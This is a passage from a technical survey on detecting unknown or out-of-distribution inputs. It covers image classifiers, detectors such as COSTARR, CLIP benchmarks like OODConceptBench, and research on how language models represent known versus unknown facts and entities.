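Suppose Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75, which rises to 0.88 with the best directions, while the oracle reaches 0.95. Of the 0.25 shortfall from a perfect score, missing information accounts for 0.05, irrelevant directions for 0.13 and other faults in the score for 0.07. For the two transformers, irrelevant directions explained nearly all of the gap between the detector and the oracle.

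The useful directions depend on what is unknown, so an engineer can't simply keep those and discard the rest. In one network, the directions that best revealed unknown objects made textures, plants and animals harder to detect.

"Irreducible" is slightly too strong for what the oracle shows. The oracle is linear, so a more flexible classifier might find differences that it misses, and retraining the network would change the features. The larger gap, between what the features contain and what a detector can find without examples of the unknown, is better established. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found this gap in 19 settings with images, documents and text, using records of how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off. A linear classifier trained on labeled known and unknown inputs separated the two with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, while no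 detector without such labels closed the gap. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the AUROC was 0.88 with labels and 0.51 to 0.60 without.

Balachandran also shows that a faulty test can produce a bad result. A detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos, much worse than guessing. The network had trained on memos, and the examples that defined "known" for the detector included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

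### The familiarity hypothesis

Detectors based on class scores catch many unknown inputs. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) suggest in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that these detectors mainly respond to the absence of familiar features, rather than the presence of new ones.

Their argument starts from how the final layer computes the score for class $k$:

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj} z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ and $w_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$. Suppose the weights for the class "car" are 3 for wheels, 3 for windows, 2 for headlamps and 0 for ladders. A car with the first three features at an activity of 1 scores 8. A sofa has none of the four features and scores 0, so a detector that uses the maximum logit flags it. The sofa's cushions don't affect its score. A fire engine has the same three features as the car and its ladder adds 0, so it also scores 8 and passes as a car.

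Several kinds of evidence support the hypothesis. In a network trained on six classes of small photographs, known images strongly activated about 10 features on average, while images from four unknown classes activated about 6. Other researchers had already found that unknown images tend to have shorter feature vectors, meaning lower overall activity.

Dietterich and Guyer blurred the object in images and left the background sharp to find out which features respond to the object itself. Their network knew eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and they tested it on seven others, including cats and cars. In the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit, weak activity in features that normally signal the object's presence lowered the score by 6.2. Features whose low activity normally signals the class lowered it by 1.1, and all other features lowered it by 0.2. Across 857 unknown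 images, the features that normally signal the object's presence accounted for virtually all the variation in the novelty score.

Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions. The first was that the maximum logit would beat Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only the features that matter to each class. The table shows AUROCs for both methods.

| Images | Known classes | Unknown classes | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
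|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 10 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 | 4 | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier unknowns | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder unknowns | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.515 |

The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would make it look novel. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540. The third was that training on extra classes would improve detection by giving the network more specific features. Adding 80 training classes to the 10 known ones in CIFAR-100, while still scoring each image only on the original 10, raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

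The blurring experiment is the most direct evidence because it traces the drop in the score to particular features. The predictions fit the hypothesis, but they also fit others. For example, extra classes should help on almost any theory in which better features make better detectors. The evidence about short feature vectors doesn't hold for every network. Rabinowitz and colleagues find no consistent pattern, and they point out that PostMax, a successful detector from the previous year, relies on unknown images having longer vectors than known ones.

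Dietterich and Guyer compare these networks to kittens in an experiment by Blakemore and Cooper, who raised some among only vertical stripes and others among only horizontal ones. Each group was later almost blind to lines in the direction it hadn't seen. Dietterich and Guyer also expect a familiarity detector to wrongly accept a photograph that contains both a known object and an unknown one, because the known object supplies all the familiar features. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

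### Putting the discarded information back

The fire engine's ladder did activate a feature, but the weight of 0 removed it from the score. Rabinowitz and colleagues think this happens on a large scale. Each class needs to ignore features that matter only to other classes, so training gives those features small weights. This helps the network to choose among known classes but hides unexpected activity that could reveal an unknown one. They call this the attenuation hypothesis, and their detector, COSTARR, uses the features both before and after weighting:

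1. It finds the class with the highest score.
2. It multiplies each feature by that class's weight and joins the weighted features to the unweighted ones in a single list.
3. It measures the cosine similarity between this list and the average list for the class's training images, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the similarity by the class score, which it has also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

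For the average car, the unweighted features are (1, 1, 1, 0) and the weighted features are (3, 3, 2, 0). Suppose the fire engine's ladder has an activity of 5, so its unweighted features are (1, 1, 1, 5) but its weighted features are the same as the car's. The cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.71, which becomes 0.85 after rescaling, while the average car gets 1. If a class score of 8 rescales to 0.8, the car's final score is 0.80 and the fire engine's is 0.68. A threshold can now separate the two inputs, even though their class scores were identical.

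The effect is larger in a real network. For one ImageNet class, the average class score was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the unknown images that most resembled that class. The average COSTARR score was 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the unknown ones.

Rabinowitz and colleagues compared detectors by operational open-set accuracy, the overall accuracy on known and unknown images at a threshold chosen beforehand on other data. The table shows their results for NINCO, a collection of unknown images that its makers checked for ImageNet classes.

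| Network | Maximum softmax probability | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| ViT-H | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Hiera-H | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

COSTARR ranked first on every network and also on three other collections of unknown images. It needs no retraining and little extra computation. Its improvement over the softmax baseline on NINCO was 0.02 to 0.04, which is useful but does not solve the problem.

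The results support the method more strongly than the theory behind it. On Hiera-H, COSTARR scored 0.812 on a measure that needs no threshold, while PostMax scored 0.784. Versions of COSTARR that used only the unweighted or only the weighted features scored 0.809 and 0.807, so most of the gain over PostMax seems to come from comparing an image with the average for its class, whichever features the comparison uses. The choice of features mattered much more on ResNet-50, where the weighted features alone scored 0.365, the unweighted ones alone 0.681 and the full method 0.699. COSTARR can't recover information that the features never contained, so it offers no obvious help with dogs whose features match those of cats.

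Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, look for new features in the input itself. They use a type of network whose calculation for an image reduces to one set of weights, which show which parts of the image the network used. The less these weights resemble the image, the more of it the network has left unused, and they add this amount to an ordinary familiarity score. The method reduced missed anomalies by up to 40%. But they used knowledge of the anomalies to choose the best threshold for each class, so an engineer without that knowledge might gain less.

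### Adding an "other" class

The most obvious remedy for forced choice, adding an "anything else" option to a classifier that chooses between "cat" and "dog", only partly works. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) explains why by distinguishing known unknowns, which engineers can supply as negative examples, from unknown unknowns, which they can't. A "background" class learns to cover only the known unknowns.

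Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure similarly depends on which outside images are chosen. An "other" class, like the generated training examples that Zhou discussed, works only where engineers can predict what inputs will arrive. Li and colleagues doubt that the makers of self-driving cars can do this, since each new obstacle may be different.

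### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

Another approach is to ask several networks. An ensemble consists of networks trained separately on the same data, while a Bayesian method considers many sets of weights that the data make plausible. Both can split uncertainty about the label into two parts:

$$\mathcal{H}(\mathbb{E}[p]) = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{H}(p)] + \mathcal{I}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over networks. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each network, which is aleatoric. The second, $\mathcal{I}$, is their disagreement, which is epistemic. If two networks each give 50% to "car" and 50% to "truck", the total is 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. If one gives 100% to "car" and the other gives 100% to "truck", the total is still 0.69, but all of it is disagreement. Researchers hope that networks will disagree about inputs unlike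 their training data.

Li and colleagues object that this still measures uncertainty about which known label is right. They add that with unlimited data on the known classes, only one set of weights would remain plausible and the disagreement would vanish, though unknown inputs would still exist. To illustrate this, they trained a Bayesian final layer on fixed features from an ImageNet network to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the detector got worse and approached the performance of a single network.

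That experiment tests a weak form of the remedy, because every version of the final layer shared the same features. If those features make an unknown input, such as a dog, look exactly like a truck, all the versions will agree. Separately trained networks can learn different features, and several may fit the known data equally well but disagree about the dog. Dietterich and Guyer similarly expect only modest gains from modelling uncertainty over familiar features, and think that ensembles need to explore different representations to do much better.

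### Larger models and broader training

Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more features, so they are more likely to represent whatever makes an unknown input different. Li and colleagues found a clear improvement. The table compares the FPR@95 of an ordinary ImageNet network, ResNet-50, with that of a very large one, ViT-G/14, first trained on unlabeled internet images using a method called DINOv2. ImageNet-OOD contains classes outside the 1,000 known ones.

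| Network | Unknown images | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ViT-G/14 | ImageNet-OOD | 56.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-G/14 | Textures | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Even so, the large network accepted nearly half of the ImageNet-OOD images. Its oracle error on them was over 5%, and its best practical detector performed well below the oracle. The features improved with scale, but choosing the relevant ones remained a problem.

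Broad training also doesn't replace knowledge of the task. In Yang and colleagues' 2025 study of single kinds of image, a detector based on unmodified DINOv2 features accepted as known 0.9% of inputs from outside the field, such as digits shown to a medical system, but 79.7% of those from new classes within it. A ResNet that they had trained further on the task accepted 38.9% of inputs from outside the field and 61.8% of those from new classes. Further training had made new classes somewhat easier to detect but had removed much of the network's ability to detect a completely different kind of image.

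Yang and colleagues therefore recommend two detectors in sequence. The first uses the unmodified features to reject images from outside the field, and the second uses the trained network to detect new classes within it. Their 2026 method runs only one network after training. During training, that network learns to reproduce the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the known classes. Across eight collections, this reduced the FPR@95 for images from outside the field by 11 to 13 percentage points with three distance-based detectors, while maintaining classification accuracy.

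### Are these detectors useful anyway?

A low class score is evidence of novelty because unknown inputs often lack familiar features, but it doesn't measure novelty itself. Doctors similarly use a thermometer to check for infection because infections often cause fever, even though it only measures temperature.

Benchmarks give this defence some support. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports high AUROCs for several detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with unknown inputs that include images of butterflies and handwritten digits. The scores overlapped too much to distinguish the kinds of unknown input, but a detector doesn't need to tell them apart to flag them as unknown. Li and colleagues themselves accept that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection.

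A stronger version of the defence is that detection will improve as classifiers do, but the evidence only partly supports this. Dietterich and Guyer cite Vaze and colleagues, who found that a well-trained classifier using the maximum logit could match specialised methods. Among the 54 networks Li and colleagues studied, detection improved almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that level, networks with similar accuracy differed more in how well they detected unknown images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) averaged the results of 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. Detection first improved with accuracy, then got worse among the most accurate versions. The best detector also depended on how the network had been trained, so an engineer can't choose a detector by the network's accuracy alone.

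The thermometer comparison also shows the limit of this defence, since a high class score doesn't rule out an unknown class any more than a normal temperature rules out infection. These detectors are therefore easier to justify as an extra source of warnings than as proof that an input is safe to label. How much they help depends on whether the unknown inputs in deployment resemble those used in testing.

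Gains from pretraining also need careful interpretation. Some of the best networks in Li and colleagues' comparison had trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection before learning the 1,000 known classes, and the "unknown" test images in ImageNet-OOD came from the same collection. These networks detected unknown images much better although their accuracy had hardly changed, probably because they had already learned about the classes the test counted as unknown.

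## What counts as unknown to a model pretrained on internet data

A network trained on ImageNet-21K may already have learned the classes labeled unknown in a later test. This is normal for a model trained on much of the internet. Its training wasn't limited to a fixed set of classes, so the labels for a particular task don't cover everything it has learned.

### Outside the task or unknown to the model

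Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, such as captions. Models like CLIP have one encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a phrase, and training brings the lists for matching images and phrases closer together. To classify an image, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a horse", and the model picks the phrase whose list has the highest cosine similarity to the image's list. The user can change the phrases without retraining the model.

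Suppose a vet uses a model pretrained on internet data to label photos as "cat", "dog" or "horse". A zebra is outside the task because none of the labels fits it. But the model has probably learned from many captioned pictures of zebras, and it would choose "zebra" if the vet added that label. Conversely, if the vet adds a label for a breed that breeders created last month, the breed is part of the task but the model may not recognise it.

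An input is outside the task if its true class is missing from the user's list. It is unknown to the model if the model can't recognise it whatever labels the user offers. The hotel robot's unknown inputs were also outside its task, and vice versa, because its list of names came from its training pictures. The two problems need different remedies. The vet can deal with zebras by adding a label, but the new breed may require more training.

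Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, show how much the result of a conventional test depends on which data are treated as known. They used CLIP to compare the same 30,752 unusual images with three collections of ordinary ones, each serving in turn as the known data. CLIP's knowledge did not change, but the AUROC was 0.83 with photographs of pets, 0.74 with another collection of everyday photographs (STL-10) and 0.40, worse than guessing, with CIFAR-100.

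### OODConceptBench

Luo and colleagues built OODConceptBench, a benchmark that doesn't need a list of known classes. It pairs each image with one phrase and checks whether a given model matches the two. The 560 phrases fall into seven categories, including fictional things, fine textures, culturally specific things and things affected by change over time.

They collected images from web searches and image generators, then used one version of CLIP to remove those that resembled common ImageNet classes or a set of rarer ones. The full set contains the remaining 30,752 images. The harder set contains the 14,285 of these that the same version of CLIP rated as having low similarity to their own phrase.

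A model $m$ recognises concept $a$ in image $x$ if

$$\cos(f_m(x), g_m(a)) > \tau_m$$

where $f_m$ is its image encoder, $g_m$ its text encoder and $\tau_m$ its threshold. Similarities have different scales in different models, so Luo and colleagues set each threshold separately:

1. They took 2,000 background images, 500 each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100, STL-10 and a collection of pets.
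2. For each background image, they found its highest similarity to any of the 553 phrases that have an image in the full set.
3. They sorted these 2,000 values from lowest to highest and used the 1,901st as the threshold. A new background image of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of matching any of the phrases.

Recognition across the 37 models tested ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set and from 0.5% to 59.6% on the harder set. It didn't rise steadily with the models' release year.

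| Release year | Models | Average recognition, full set | Average recognition, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

These averages depend heavily on which models are in each group. Two weak models from the DataComp family account for much of the fall in 2023, and without them that year's averages would be 70.0% and 46.2%. The best model on both sets also came out in 2023. The 2021 figure for the harder set is low partly because three of the five models are versions of the network whose low scores were used to choose the harder images. All four models from 2025 belong to one family, SigLIP2. The table is therefore weak evidence of either improvement or decline, and Luo and colleagues call their comparisons between years descriptive.

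The differences between categories are clearer. On the harder set, the models recognised 68.9% of fictional and synthetic things on average but only 24.6% of fine-grained things and textures. A model can be familiar with things that don't exist, such as dragons, because the internet has many pictures of them.

An image that scores above the threshold matches its phrase better than about 95% of background images match any phrase, but the model might still give a similar, wrong phrase a higher score. A picture of a zebra might pass the threshold for both "zebra" and "horse", and the test would count the zebra as recognised even if "horse" scored higher.

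A score below the threshold doesn't prove ignorance either. The model might do better with different wording, and some images may not show what their phrase describes. Luo and colleagues left ordinary web search errors in the data and relied on later filters to deal with them. The first two filters may remove some wrong images, but the last selects images that match their phrase poorly, so any remaining errors are likely to end up in the harder set.

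All 37 models tested on the benchmark are image-text matching models released between 2021 and 2025. The leading models of late 2026 were not tested, so the results don't show which concepts they fail to recognise.

### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

When an image belongs to none of the listed classes, a model's knowledge can make it more confident in a wrong label. In *Beyond Retraining*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on pictures of household and office objects, using a list of labels that included "computer" but not "keyboard". CLIP labelled nearly all the keyboards "computer", and it similarly matched over half of the unlisted classes to particular listed ones.

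This happens because CLIP uses softmax, which compares only the listed classes. CLIP first divides each similarity by a constant $t$, and a smaller $t$ makes small differences count for more. Suppose $t$ is 0.01 and a picture of a keyboard has a similarity of 0.24 to "computer" and 0.20 to "desk". The difference of 0.04 makes "computer" $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as "desk", so "computer" gets 98%. If the user adds "keyboard" and its similarity is 0.29, "keyboard" gets over 99%. The model could already distinguish keyboards from computers, but it couldn't answer "keyboard" until that label was on the list.

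Adding labels for things outside the task is a practical remedy if the user can guess what will turn up. Luo and colleagues mention one method, NegLabel, that adds such "negative" labels. Many other methods retrain the model to push unknown images away from the known classes. Li, Li and colleagues object that this distorts what the model has learned, because keyboards, for example, are related to computers.

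Their own method leaves the model unchanged. It takes the images about which CLIP is least certain, finds the main directions in their features, and removes part of every image's features along those directions before scoring the images again. On nine benchmarks, it matched or beat leading methods that retrain the model. But a keyboard that CLIP confidently labels "computer" won't be among the uncertain images, so the method can catch it only if the keyboard's features share directions with those of other unlisted objects.

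### Estimating what a language model knows

A language model can answer questions on almost any subject without a list of labels. Outsiders usually can't inspect all the text it learned from, so they lack both the stored examples that the minimum-distance definition uses and the record of past experience in Boult and colleagues' framework. They have to estimate what the model knows from its answers or its internal activity.

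Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method based on answers in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different prompts, each beginning with four solved examples of similar questions. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers generated with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

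| Category | Correct answers | Example question | Right answer | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | most probable answer right for all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| Maybe known | most probable answer right for some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | 23% |
| Weakly known | only some of the random answers right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | 17% |
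| Unknown | none right | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues checked the "unknown" category by training the model further on other questions and testing it again. It still got at most 3.2% of the "unknown" questions right. When they used fewer than ten prompts to classify the questions, the model later answered more of the supposedly unknown ones correctly, so a few wrong answers aren't enough to show that a fact is unknown. They still call measuring a model's knowledge an open problem, because nobody has an independent record of what the model knows.

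The method can also count a fact as known when it isn't. A model that has learned nothing about Scott McGrew will sometimes answer "journalist" by chance, because few occupations are common. One correct answer in 170 is better evidence of knowledge when the question has thousands of plausible answers.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a related distinction among false answers. It uses "confabulation" for errors that persist however the user asks. In these cases, the fact may be absent from the model's memory, or the model may be unable to retrieve it. A "semantic illusion" is an error on a fact that the model states correctly when the question is worded differently, or even on another attempt at the same question.

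Gekhman and colleagues found that, during further training, PaLM learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and that learning the unknown facts made it worse at questions it could previously answer. When half the training facts were unknown, its accuracy on test questions peaked at 43.0% and fell to 38.8% with longer training.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) traces this kind of damage to similarity between names. The experiments trained a model on facts about invented places, some with names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random codes as names. The more the model's representations of the new names resembled those of real cities, the more it forgot facts it had already learned.

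### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of knowledge inside two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They then scored each feature by how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones, or the reverse.

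The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 song titles from after the models' training had ended. As expected, the features for unknown names were more active on these titles, although some of the titles may have appeared in older text.

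These features influence whether a model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and also declined a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

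In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. Features associated with "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and answers suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model therefore answers "basketball", but it says it can't find a record of Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

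The researchers warn that this is only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the unknown-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to raise features far above their normal activity to get interesting effects.

### When a familiar name triggers an invented answer

The same circuit can produce a false answer without any interference. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he didn't write. Some of the features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

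Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that Claude can make up an answer when it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. In Karpathy's case, however, the model also knew that he works on deep learning, which made its guess plausible. Recognising his name suppressed the model's default refusal, even though the question was about a paper.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and factual accuracy separately in four Polish language models called Bielik. In each of four subjects, Brzezinka asked the models about 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The concentration of activity among a model's neurons before it began to answer separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and from obscure real ones with 0.96 to 1.00, even in the smallest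 model.

Accuracy depended much more on size. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, described 19 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, did so for none. Under more lenient grading, which excused omissions and cut-off answers, the counts rose to 33 and 6. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement. In 2,520 responses about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the four models declined to answer only twice and hedged once. The internal difference between familiar and unfamiliar names had almost no effect on whether they answered.

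*Contrastive Projection* (2026) shows that in the small model Phi-2, the familiar names Curie and Newton call up "radioactivity" and "gravity", while the invented name Halvard Kessler calls up only fragments of names. The model can still be equally confident in its answers about real and invented people, so its confidence alone doesn't show whether it is recalling an answer or inventing one.

Newer commercial models also make mistakes with familiar names. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on the names of 995 public figures, of which the models recognised 93% to 99%. Wang and Song then gave these names to ordinary people in short texts and asked the models to label only what each text supported. When a text stated facts that differed from the celebrity's, no model substituted the remembered ones. But when a text mentioned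 only that the person had joined a choir, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for an invented name. It did this only for celebrities it recognised. Like John's twin at the hotel, the person in the text is a new individual, even though the name is familiar. A one-sentence reminder that the person might share a famous name eliminated the error.

Fame sometimes makes errors less likely. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes tests in which models chose between two scientists. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. In one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Models have probably learned more about famous people, which helps them rule out a wrong answer. The risk of error is greatest when a model is familiar with a name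 but not with the particular fact.

### Is appearing in training enough?

A model can't always use information that was in its training data. Poland's most famous athletes almost certainly appeared many times in the smallest Bielik model's training data, yet the model couldn't describe them reliably. Brzezinka cites earlier findings that models recall facts about popular subjects better and need many supporting documents to learn obscure facts. A model can also lose a fact it once had, as PaLM did when it learned new ones. Counting everything in the training data as known would miss these gaps and leave very little on the public internet unknown to a large model. Boult and colleagues' definition of world novelty works roughly this way, because it compares a new state with everything the agent has experienced.

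A model can also answer a question that never appeared in its training data by combining facts that did. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it combined the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced its internal concept of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Goel and colleagues' definition fits such cases better, because it doesn't count something as novel to an agent that can derive it.

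Training data are still useful evidence, because a model can't have memorised something that first appeared after its training ended. Ferrando and colleagues tested recent songs for this reason. But the data alone can't show which facts a model has learned, and a test of its answers needs a standard for how reliable they must be. In Gekhman and colleagues' collection, 64% of the facts count as known to PaLM if one correct answer in 170 is enough, and 24% if its most probable answer has to be right with every prompt. The looser standard suits an engineer who wants to find facts entirely new to a model before training it further, while someone who will rely on a single answer needs the stricter one.
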